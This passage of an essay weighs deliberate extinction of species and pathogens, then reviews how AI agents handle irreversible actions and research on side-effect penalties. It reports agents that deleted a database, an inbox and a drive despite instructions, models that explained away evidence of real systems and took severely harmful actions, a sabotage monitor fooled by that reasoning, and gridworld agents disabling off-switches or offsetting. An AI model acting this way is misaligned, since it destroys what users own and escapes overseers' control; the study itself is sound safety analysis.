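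The United States came close to such a rule with its Endangered Species Act of 1973. A law article, *Preservation of Species*, observes that taking the ban literally would mean defending every species "no matter how inconsequential the benefits or how great the costs". The Act's protection of the snail darter, a small fish, then held up the Tellico Dam in Tennessee. In 1978 Congress amended the Act to create a high-level committee that could grant exemptions. This made the prohibition much like Randall and Farmer's version of the safe minimum standard, which permits an extinction only through an exceptional process.

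The best argument for an absolute prohibition rests more on the weaknesses of decision-makers than on the value of species. Officials who are allowed to make exceptions will be tempted to find them, and anyone who wants a particular result can adjust an estimate of lives saved to get it. A flat ban is easy to understand, and violations are easy for others to see. These advantages matter most when nobody can check the decision-maker's reasoning, and least when an open process can test it over several years.

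That suggests prohibiting certain ways of deciding rather than every deliberate extinction. A rule could say that no laboratory, company or AI system may end a species or destroy the last stocks of a pathogen on its own authority, whatever good it expects to do. The rule would seldom lead to many deaths, because people with the authority to approve the act still could. A ban on every deliberate extinction would prevent even them from approving one, including when the evidence in favor was overwhelming.

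### If present values are mistaken

People who weigh a mosquito species against children's lives rely on values that may be wrong. Many respectable people once approved of slavery, and later generations may judge something accepted today to be equally terrible. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), warns against locking in the values of any one period. Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims have reason to preserve their ability to recognise what is valuable and work towards it. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take time for a "long reflection" on what kind of future to pursue.

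All three philosophers are concerned mainly with humanity's whole future. Human extinction or a permanent worldwide tyranny would prevent people from correcting any of their mistakes. If eradicating a mosquito species proved to be a mistake, people couldn't undo it, but they could still correct others. If any elimination should be ruled out whatever the benefit, it is the elimination of humanity's ability to change course, because nobody could respond if the benefit turned out to be an illusion.

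A more modest form of the argument applies to species. Sparing the mosquito leaves the next generation the choice of whether to eliminate it, which eliminating it now would take away. This advantage resembles quasi-option value, except that it comes from what people may learn about their values. Bishop and Scott find a parallel in American trust law, under which trustees should take fewer risks with other people's property than they might with their own. If the living hold the world's species in trust, they should be slower to give one up than their own preferences suggest.

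How much slower depends on how seriously one takes the views one rejects. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord propose weighing what each moral view recommends by the chance that the view is correct. Suppose sparing a mosquito species would lead to 100,000 more deaths than ending it, and the government sees a 5 per cent chance that the extinction would be as bad as a million deaths and otherwise gives it no weight. The extinction then counts as the equivalent of 50,000 deaths, too few to justify sparing the species. The government would need to see a chance above 10 per cent for sparing it to be the better choice. It should also give sparing the species some extra weight, because later people may settle the question and act on their answer. But the million-death figure is invented, and comparing the stakes on different moral views is one of the main difficulties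 the book discusses.

One objection is that later generations may make worse choices. MacAskill himself argues that history could have gone differently and left slavery in place. If one generation keeps the smallpox virus for wiser successors, a later government could use it as a weapon. This objection limits the argument for keeping options open but doesn't defeat it, because an option is still worth keeping if good successors could use it well and bad ones could do little harm with it. The mosquito fits that description much better than the virus does.

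The objection that keeping options open harms people now is harder to answer. A child who dies of malaria loses every choice she would have made, and no later generation can reverse her death. Trustees also have duties to beneficiaries who are already alive. Moral uncertainty is a poor reason to let hundreds of thousands of people die so that someone in the next century can reconsider. It is still a good reason to prefer suppression to extinction when the two would save almost the same number of people, or to pay for a captive colony before the wild population disappears.

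### The smallpox campaign as a test

The campaign to eradicate smallpox in nature is one test of these rules, because almost nobody now thinks it was wrong. The choice did not look obvious beforehand. In 1953 most national delegates opposed a proposal for a five-year eradication programme, according to Works in Progress' *How the world wiped out smallpox for under two billion dollars*. They called smallpox a regional problem and feared failure would damage WHO's credibility. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, revived the idea in 1958, and WHO stepped up the campaign in 1967.

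| Rule | Reading that allows the campaign | Reading that forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution | Doubts about success are no reason to delay affordable protection | None |
| Strong precaution | Smallpox is the threat, so governments must act | The campaign is the threat, so its supporters must first prove it harmless |
| Maximin | Even a failed campaign would save lives | A failed campaign would change nothing and waste money, or a successful one would leave people without immunity |
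| Safe minimum standard | Sparing the virus would cost far too many lives | The virus is a resource to protect under all conditions |
| Absolute ban on deliberate extinction | The ban excludes viruses, or stored samples mean that the virus is not extinct | The ban covers viruses and any extinction in the wild |

Weak precaution gives the clearest support for eradicating smallpox. Nobody could be sure the campaign would succeed, and WHO's efforts against malaria and yaws (a bacterial infection) both fell short of eradication. But the cost was small. Works in Progress puts it at under $2 billion in today's money, and estimates that the United States alone was spending about $1 billion a year on routine vaccination and keeping the disease out.

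Strong precaution both supports the smallpox eradication campaign and rules it out, as Sunstein would expect. Smallpox was killing people, but the vaccine could also cause serious reactions, a few of them fatal, and nobody could prove that ending the virus in nature would have no bad effects. Steel's consistency requirement resolves the conflict. A version of the principle concerned with well-documented threats of mass death supports the campaign without also ruling it out, because the vaccine did far less harm than the disease.

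What maximin recommends depends on which worst case one considers. The yaws campaign missed its goal but still cut cases by about 95 per cent, so even a failed smallpox campaign would probably have left people better off. A more troubling possibility was that the campaign would succeed, countries would stop vaccinating, and the virus would then return from a laboratory or as a weapon. A delegate who foresaw this and followed maximin strictly could have voted to let smallpox go on killing people. Gardiner's conditions would have ruled out that argument, because health officials knew from long experience how deadly smallpox was and nobody could call the gain from ending it unimportant. The decision would then have needed some other rule.

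An absolute ban on eliminations is defensible only if it leaves out the case that counts against it. Wienhues and colleagues report that early environmental ethicists largely agreed that extinctions caused by people were wrong, but made exceptions for cases such as the smallpox virus. Anyone who makes that exception because of the lives at stake is no longer treating the ban as absolute.

Bishop's version of the safe minimum standard handles smallpox eradication best. It allows the campaign because of the number of people smallpox would otherwise have killed, without assuming that viruses don't count or that the campaign carried no risk. But eradication succeeded, so using it as the test favours permissive rules, and a rule that allowed every elimination would also have passed. Whether the standard would stop a bad elimination depends on who decides which losses are unacceptable and what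 they stand to gain.

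## How do AI agents handle actions that cannot be undone today?

A rule that no AI system may end a species on its own authority works only if the system stops before taking an irreversible action. The evidence on whether AI agents do stop comes from more ordinary work, such as writing software, answering customers and sorting files.

### A million actions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how people used its agents in late 2025 and early 2026. Its report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the service that lets other businesses build products on Claude. A tool call is a single action an agent takes through software, such as running code or sending a message.

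Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the calls by hand, so they had Claude classify each one in context, including the instructions and conversation that led up to it. Claude scored risk from 1, for an action with no consequences if something went wrong, to 10, for one that could do substantial harm. It also scored the agent's independence from 1 to 10. The researchers relied on Claude's general judgement instead of defining each score, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for measuring the risk or independence of a single action.

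Three other estimates from the sample bear more directly on irreversible actions.

| Share of tool calls | What Claude judged | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | The action appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer | Whether an action can be undone may depend on things Claude could not see |
| 80% | The agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval | A single safeguard was enough, however weak |
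| 73% | A person appeared to be involved in some way | Claude sometimes found a person where there was none |

When the researchers checked Claude's work, it was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement that did not exist. They therefore treat their estimates of human involvement as upper limits. Even if the 73 per cent figure is correct, about 270,000 calls in the sample showed no sign of human involvement.

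People had some part in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

### Why a small share can still matter

About 8,000 actions make up that 0.8 per cent of the sample. The share is low partly because the study counts every small step. If a coding agent edits files 200 times and then deletes a database, the deletion is only about 0.5 per cent of its actions but could do nearly all the damage.

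Even when irreversible actions are rare, a long task can be likely to include one. If each call independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many long tasks would include none and others several.

We can't conclude from the three percentages together that people supervise most irreversible actions. People might watch those actions more closely than others, or most of them might be among the 27 per cent of calls with no apparent human involvement.

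The 0.8 per cent also covers losses of very different sizes. An email to the wrong customer is embarrassing, but a second email may correct the mistake. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories was among the groups of actions that Claude rated riskiest, with an average risk score of 4.8. The agents doing this had little independence, and Anthropic cannot tell which actions in its data were real and which were tests. But moving containers in a laboratory is much closer to the decisions that matter for stored viruses than editing code is.

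### What a model can miss

Whether a deletion can be undone usually depends on whether another copy exists. A model that sees only the command and the surrounding conversation may be unable to determine this. It could classify a harmless deletion as irreversible, or rely on backups that stopped months ago.

The study also looked at each call separately, because Anthropic had no reliable way to link calls into complete tasks. An agent might delete a backup while the original survives, then delete the original. Each step could look recoverable on its own, although together they destroy the data.

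Estimates of rare categories are especially sensitive to labelling mistakes. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5 per cent of reversible actions as irreversible, those errors would make up more than half of the 0.8 per cent of actions it labelled irreversible. If it mislabelled no reversible actions but missed half of the irreversible ones, the true share of irreversible actions would be 1.6 per cent.

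Another difficulty is that Claude was classifying the actions of agents that also ran on Claude. If the model tends to miss a certain kind of permanent loss when it acts, it may miss the same kind when it classifies. Human reviewers or another developer's model would be a more independent check.

The study is good evidence that most of what agents do is routine. It is much weaker evidence of how they handle irreversible actions, because the 0.8 per cent figure measures only how common those actions are, not whether the agent paused before taking them.

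Anthropic has some evidence about when Claude Code, its programming agent, pauses during a task. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. But only 11 per cent of its stops were to get approval before acting, and it more often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

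### Watching instead of approving

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. New users turned approval off completely in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. It argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, because that would slow people down without necessarily improving safety.

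The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in more than 90 per cent of cases, even experienced users do not intervene. Some of them may not be watching, while others may be watching closely and seeing nothing wrong.

In most programming, someone can find a mistake later and restore an earlier version. But an irreversible action has to be stopped before it happens, and it may be over too quickly for anyone to step in.

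### Three deletions

*AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that a Claude-powered coding agent called Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. The company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was monitoring the agent but could not stop it.

The agent did have a written rule. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted an instruction that began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and made an exception for explicit requests. The quoted rule mentioned git, a tool for tracking versions of code, but not databases. The agent added, "I violated every principle I was given." A language model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its actions, even when it reads like a confession. It is clearer that the agent had enough access to delete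 the data and that nothing outside the model stopped it in time.

In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw began rapidly deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, even though she had told it to "confirm before acting". She had to switch off her computer to stop it. Yue had first tested the agent on a dummy inbox. She later said her real inbox was so large that the agent lost her original instruction, and she called the episode a "rookie mistake".

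An agent can lose an instruction because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, notes that software may shorten a long conversation without the user knowing which parts the model can still see. Yue's request for confirmation was part of the conversation, so it could be lost this way. If the email program itself had refused to delete anything without her approval, the messages would have been safe even if the agent had lost her instruction.

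The third case involved Google's Antigravity, a programming tool with a built-in agent. In December 2025, a photographer in Greece known only as Tassos M was using it to sort files when it reportedly deleted everything on a hard drive. He accepted part of the blame for trusting it so much. The mistake would have done less harm if the agent had been able to change only the folders it was working on.

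ICAEW does not report how much any of the three recovered, so it is hard to say whether these losses were irreversible. The deletion might have meant a few days' work if a hosting company or email provider had kept a copy, but it could have meant the loss of years of records if none had.

Stories about agents destroying data show that a written instruction can fail even when the person who wrote it is an expert or is watching the screen. They do not show how often agents destroy data, because people publicise dramatic failures and seldom mention deletions that went as planned.

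Companies may also disagree about whether to blame the agent. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had disrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a person typing commands. If Amazon is right, that is a good reason to limit what agents can access. Many companies may not have done so. In a Deloitte survey cited by ICAEW, 85 per cent intended to deploy agents but only 21 per cent had mature policies for governing them.

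### Mistaking the real world for a test

An agent could follow every rule about irreversible actions and still cause a permanent loss if it treated its surroundings as a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a version of this problem. It covers four cases where Anthropic's models entered real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

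The models then came across considerable evidence that the setting was real, but to varying degrees they disregarded it or explained it away. One ran tests and concluded that it was working inside a copy of the entire internet. It later recognised its mistake and stopped, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the case from earlier points.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from several points in its incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the system was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when they were shown the original evidence piece by piece, without the task's history.

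That comparison suggests the model could interpret the signs but gave them too little weight while working on a task. So people who supervise an agent can't assume it will notice when its actions have real consequences, even if it can correctly answer questions about the same evidence. An automated monitor may not help either. Anthropic found that one type, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated.

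### What developers' rules ask for

The October 2025 *Model Spec* tells OpenAI's models to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to prefer steps that are easy to reverse. If a model plans an irreversible step, it should try to limit the damage from a failure or a sudden shutdown, for example by making a backup or doing a trial run first. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to archive them instead, so the user can get them back.

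OpenAI also wanted its models to stay within a scope agreed with the user, even if going beyond it seemed to be in the user's interest. They were not to take direct action to benefit humanity unless someone explicitly told them to. If a health officer asked an agent that followed these rules to end malaria locally, it would have to check with the officer before arranging a gene drive.

The rules on side effects are less useful when the user wants the permanent loss, as when a ministry tells an agent to arrange the extinction of a mosquito species. Other rules, such as those against serious harm, might still apply. But carefully controlling side effects cannot establish whether the ministry had any right to make that decision for neighbouring countries.

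In the 2025 version, a model should do nothing if two of its highest-level rules conflict. This makes more sense for an AI agent than for a health ministry, because a person can usually still act after the agent has stopped. But stopping is not always safe. If an agent ran the freezers that held the last cells of an extinct animal, it could destroy those cells by doing nothing.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that models should balance the guidance on side effects against other aims, such as finishing a task quickly and effectively, so irreversibility is one consideration among several. That is sensible for emails, where a user may reasonably prefer speed, but when an action would destroy the last sample of a virus, the time saved should count for almost nothing. A model has to recognise which kind of case it faces.

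OpenAI has since revised the rules. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, introduced a version based on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had moved the rule on side effects from the "root" level, which nobody using a model can override, to a default that users can explicitly switch off.

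Mowshowitz regretted the change but also reported one Anthropic model's assessment that it made no practical difference, because users could already authorise such effects. That is plausible when users risk only their own files, but less reassuring when others would bear the loss. The 2025 rule also called for minimal disruption to people not using the model, and a user who waives such a rule removes those people's protection too, unless another rule covers them.

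OpenAI kept a related rule at the root level. Its models must treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when someone describes the task as a simulation. A model that followed this rule would not have relied on the mistaken assurances in Anthropic's security exercises. But a tester who wrongly believes that a system is sealed off could use the exception to instruct a model to treat its effects as unreal. Mowshowitz also found it odd that the rule mentions only *side* effects, since an action's direct effects must be real as well.

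In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic writes that humanity doesn't need to get everything about the transition to powerful AI right, but does need to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". This is an aim for society as a whole, far broader than a rule about backups. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue.

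Specific rules and general judgement suit different kinds of failure. With a specific rule, developers know what to test, and users know what they can complain about when a model breaks it. But the quoted PocketOS rule named one kind of command, and the agent destroyed something else. A model with sound general judgement might have applied the same caution to a database. Judgement is harder for outsiders to check than a rule, though, and in the security incidents models used theirs to explain away inconvenient evidence.

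### Testing whether models follow the rules

Neither document proves how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, partly because training can teach behaviour that conflicts with it and can never cover every situation.

To measure the gap, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals in March 2026, a set of test scenarios that tries to cover as many of the document's statements as possible. OpenAI interprets the results as evidence of real and broad improvement over time, and attributes a small part of the apparent gain to judging older models by newer rules. But the tests use only a few examples to cover a wide range of behaviour, from following instructions to tone. A good overall result could therefore hide poor handling of the few cases where an action cannot be undone.

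Anthropic came closer to testing this problem when it built a simulated version of its security exercises. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, acted similarly in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test cannot show whether they would have held back in a real one. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results outside the laboratory.

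A more informative benchmark would give agents long tasks with a few irreversible steps hidden among many routine ones. It would count both how often an agent stopped before a permanent loss and how often it stopped unnecessarily. Without the second count, an agent that asked permission for everything would get a perfect score, although OpenAI warns that constant requests can lead users to approve without thinking.

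### Deleted files and lost species

All of this evidence concerns losses far smaller than the loss of a species. A deleted database can ruin a business, but its owner may have a copy and can often rebuild most of the contents from other records, while nobody can rebuild a species from records of it. In addition, nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's study came from software engineering, where people can test an agent's work and reverse most of its mistakes.

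In one respect, the deletions may make the danger seem greater than it is. An agent can erase a database with a single command, but releasing modified mosquitoes or destroying a virus collection requires buildings, equipment and weeks or months of cooperation from many people, any of whom might ask who had approved it.

In another respect they may understate it. Developers improve their agents by learning from mistakes, and they have many cases of deleted files to learn from. The first time an agent helped to end a species by mistake, developers could learn from it only after the species was gone.

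The two kinds of loss can also be connected, because laboratories rely on records to know what they hold. The forgotten smallpox vials in Maryland show that these records can be incomplete. If an agent wrongly marked the only sample of a strain as a duplicate, a technician who trusted the inventory might destroy the sample, and correcting the record afterwards would not bring it back.

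## Can caution about irreversible effects be built into an AI system's objective?

Summer Yue's agent deleted her email after losing her instruction to confirm first. Caution would be harder to lose if it were part of the agent's objective, the score it learns to maximise. Researchers have been trying to write objectives that include caution for about a decade, because an ordinary objective leaves out almost everything people care about.

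Suppose designers reward a robot only for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest route. Walking into the vase saves the robot a second and doesn't lower its score. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, quote an earlier paper's warning that an objective covering only part of an agent's surroundings "may implicitly express indifference" to everything else. Similarly, if a health ministry scored an agent only on malaria cases, the agent would have no reason to spare the mosquito, and would choose extinction if that reduced cases even slightly faster.

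Designers could add a penalty for harming each thing they want to protect, but they would have to think of all of those things beforehand. Banning every irreversible act would not work either, because some tasks require one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Two research groups, including this one, looked instead for a general penalty that would lead an agent to walk around a vase in its path but still break the eggs. Recent work on language models builds on their two proposals.

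### Keeping other states within reach

In Krakovna and colleagues' approach, the agent's total reward at each step is

*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′).

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the agent acts, and *s*′ is a baseline state. *d* measures how far *s* departs from *s*′, and *β* sets how heavily that departure is penalized. Walking into the vase adds little to *r*, so the penalty outweighs it, whereas breaking the eggs adds a lot.

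The simplest choice for *d* is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But then any irreversible act incurs the maximum penalty, and an agent that has broken one vase has nothing more to lose by breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* measures how much the agent has closed off:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

*S* is the set of all possible states, and |*S*| is the number of states in it. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent could get from state *s* to state *x*, from 1 if it is already there to 0 if it can never get there. Taking the larger of the difference and zero means only losses count. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability across all states.

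If the agent needs *N* steps to reach a state by the best route, the state's reachability, *R*, equals *γ*ᴺ, where *γ* is a discount factor of at most 1. When *γ* is 1, only permanent losses count. When it is 0.99, a state 100 steps away has a reachability of about 0.37, so a slow recovery counts as a partial loss. By choosing *γ*, designers decide how much to treat a loss that is very slow to repair as irreversible.

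### A box in a corner

In a hypothetical task, a box sits against the wall of a small room, on the second of four squares in a row. The agent can push the box but not pull it. It gets a reward of 50 for moving the box off its square, which ends the task, and loses 1 for each step. From its starting position, the agent can push the box left into the corner in one step, or walk around and push it right in five.

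To simplify the arithmetic, let a state be just the position of the box, and let *γ* be 1. All four states remain reachable if the agent leaves the box alone or pushes it right. Pushing it left puts it in a corner, and the agent can't push it out again, so three of the four states become permanently unreachable and *d* is 3/4.

Without a penalty, the agent earns 49 by using the corner and 45 by walking round, so it uses the corner. With the penalty, it earns 49 − 0.75*β* by using the corner, so it walks round if *β* is greater than about 5.3.

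Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar test on a slightly larger grid. An agent with no penalty pushed the box into the corner, and so did one whose penalty depended only on its ability to return to the baseline. On this grid, that penalty was at its maximum whichever way the box went, because pushing the box back would leave the agent on the wrong side of it. An agent with a relative reachability penalty took the longer, safer route.

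### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner and his co-authors proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue goals other than its task. The designers supply a set of these auxiliary goals, numbered by *i*, and the penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could do on goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

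*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*),

where *R*(*s*, *a*) is now the task reward and *λ* sets the strength of the caution. The scale is the sum of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) over all the auxiliary goals, and dividing by it stops the result from depending on the units in which designers score them.

In the box example, suppose the agent has four auxiliary goals, one for having the box on each of the four squares, and each goal is worth 1. After doing nothing, the agent could still achieve any of them, so the scale is 4. Pushing the box into the corner rules out three of them, so the scaled penalty is again 3/4. The two methods agree here because there is one goal for each state.

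The auxiliary goals need not resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five were enough to make an agent cautious. They reasoned that if an agent can still pursue many arbitrary goals, it can probably still pursue the right one once the designers correct their mistake. The reasoning behind quasi-option value is similar, although neither penalty includes an estimate of what anyone will learn.

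Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. If people are about to shut an agent down, avoiding shutdown greatly increases its ability to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hold the agent back from changes that people want.

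Turner and colleagues tested the methods on five small grids. Their version of relative reachability compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted.

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
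| Disabling its own off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet that is none of its business | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its grid and used it to look nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error and compared only the next step failed the off-switch test.

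The agent could also be too cautious. When *λ* was above 1, it never reached its goal, because doing so ended the episode and with it any chance of achieving the auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore 1, and the net reward was 1 − *λ*, which is negative. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high *λ* and lowering it until the agent does useful work. Starting high is the right approach for irreversible acts, because the early failures are then failures to act.

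### The choice of baseline

Both penalties depend on what the designers compare the world with, and a poor choice can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

A penalty for irreversible effects can compare the world with its *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent penalized using either relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues call this failure *interference*. An agent with no penalty left the dish alone most of the time.

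The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is no longer penalized when he does. Now suppose a vase on the belt is about to fall off, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it to safety. In the baseline the vase breaks, so as long as it stays whole, the world differs from the baseline and the agent is penalized. In several versions of the test, the agent lifted the vase off, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior called *offsetting*.

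Under *stepwise inaction*, the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. After it rescues the vase, the next comparison starts with the vase intact, so the agent is penalised for the change at most once and gains nothing by undoing it. With this baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility avoided the bad behaviour in the box, sushi and vase tests.

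Stepwise inaction has trouble with delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Designers can fix this by having the agent predict and compare the results of acting and of doing nothing. This is easy in a grid world, but for a mosquito release whose ecological effects might take decades to appear, the agent would need a forecast covering those decades.

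A second flaw comes from treating inaction as safe. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it did nothing at any point, the car would crash, so an agent judged against that outcome isn't penalized for spilling coffee over the seats. They suggest using a better default, such as following the road, but find it hard to define one that suits every task.

### A species that is already dying out

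Suppose an agent controls the water gates of a nature reserve to keep nearby fields from flooding. A frog species in the reserve is dying out from a disease the agent did not cause. The baseline used to measure the agent's effects determines whether losing the frog counts as a side effect and whether saving it counts as interference.

| Baseline | If the agent lets the frog die out | If the agent saves it |
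|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A penalty, though the agent did not cause the loss | No penalty for the frog's survival |
| Inaction | No penalty | A penalty for as long as the frog survives, if gains count |
| Stepwise inaction | No penalty | One penalty, at the time of the rescue, if gains count |

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to save the frog. It would have the same reason to save a malaria mosquito that several governments have lawfully agreed to suppress, and therefore to obstruct those governments, because this baseline does not distinguish a loss that nobody wants from one that people have chosen.

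Under the inaction baseline, if the reserve's managers reward the agent for rescuing the frogs, it might save them, collect the reward and then let them die. Stepwise inaction avoids this because killing off the frogs after they have recovered would count as a new loss.

Stepwise inaction is the best of the three for this agent. Nobody asked it to manage the reserve's wildlife, and a flood-control system that began moving frogs on its own authority would be making a decision that belongs to others. But the penalty also gives it no reason to tell anyone that the frogs are dying, so people would have to ask for such reports separately.

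The winding-road problem is more serious if an agent looks after the last captive colony. If doing nothing means not feeding the animals, they die in the baseline, so the penalty gives them little protection from the agent's other mistakes. The designers could define inaction as continuing routine care, but that builds in their own judgment that the colony should survive.

The penalty for destroying the smallpox stocks would also have depended on the baseline. Under the World Health Assembly's 1999 terms, permission to keep the virus would have expired unless countries renewed it. A baseline that followed those terms would have included the stocks' destruction, so an agent that helped to destroy them on schedule would have received no penalty for the loss. After 2002 the default was to keep the stocks, and the same act would have counted as a large side effect. A designer who chooses a baseline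 is therefore choosing a default, which influences the outcome as much as the default did at the Assembly.

Counting states also assumes that every state matters equally. Suppose a computer describes the world as a list of things that can each be present or absent, in any combination. Permanently losing any one of them puts half the combinations out of reach, so losing a species would incur the same penalty as losing a coffee mug. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning the weights from human feedback. That is sensible, but it brings back the dispute over how much a species matters, which counting states cannot settle.

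### Staying unsure, and asking

An agent could stay uncertain about what people want and ask them when it matters, instead of treating all possibilities alike. Suppose an agent tidying a laboratory's stores gains 5 points for discarding a duplicate sample, loses 100 for discarding one that somebody needs, and loses 1 for asking. If *p* is the probability that the sample is a duplicate, discarding it at once has an expected value of 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), while asking first has an expected value of 5*p* − 1. The agent should ask unless it is more than 99 per cent sure that the sample is a duplicate. Its uncertainty makes it cautious without a separate penalty.

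An agent that is wrongly certain will not ask, however, so designers have tried to supply the right doubts. Krakovna and colleagues review several attempts:

- In *inverse reward design*, the agent treats its stated objective as evidence of what the designers meant, and considers other objectives that fit its training equally well. This can make it careful in unfamiliar situations, but it assumes that the stated objective was right for the training environment.
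- Another method lets the agent change some features of the world freely and ask a supervisor about the rest. It relies on a list of features, and no question will arise about something that is missing from the list.
- An agent could also learn caution from people's feedback. Krakovna's group thought it unclear how far such a habit would extend beyond the situations in which people had given feedback.

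Recent tests of language models support that last doubt. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and told them to ask for clarification if a request was ambiguous. On the 45 ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding an email when two messages fitted the description, the models acted without asking 38.8 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 20 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2. Models acted without asking about 11 per cent of the time when the item stood alone, but 76 per cent of the time when it belonged to a thread, series or other linked structure.

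Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, and it measured whether an agent exceeded its permission, not how much harm followed. The pattern is still worrying for stored samples and species, which are rarely isolated items.

Training can teach a model to ask before it acts, but the habit may not carry over to new tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, labelled each tool in a simulated office by its effect and trained small models to get the user's confirmation before any "destructive" action. They counted sending an email as destructive because the recipients can't unread it. Their main model took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 tasks before training, and none afterwards on tasks of the same kind.

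The models were then tested with online-shop tools that had not appeared in training. The untrained model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times in 547 tasks, but two trained versions did so 24 and 37 times. The trained models had apparently tied the habit of seeking confirmation to the names of the office tools. Stating each tool's effect in its description and varying the tool names in training reduced the number only to 19. None of the trained models learned to ask which of two people with the same name the user meant. Larger models may generalise better, but a developer would need to test that on tools the model has never used.

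Asking questions can also interrupt work. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, and may therefore stop when the user expects it to continue. Such interruptions are trivial compared with the loss of a species, but a company that wants its software finished may train the model to stop asking.

### From grids to language models

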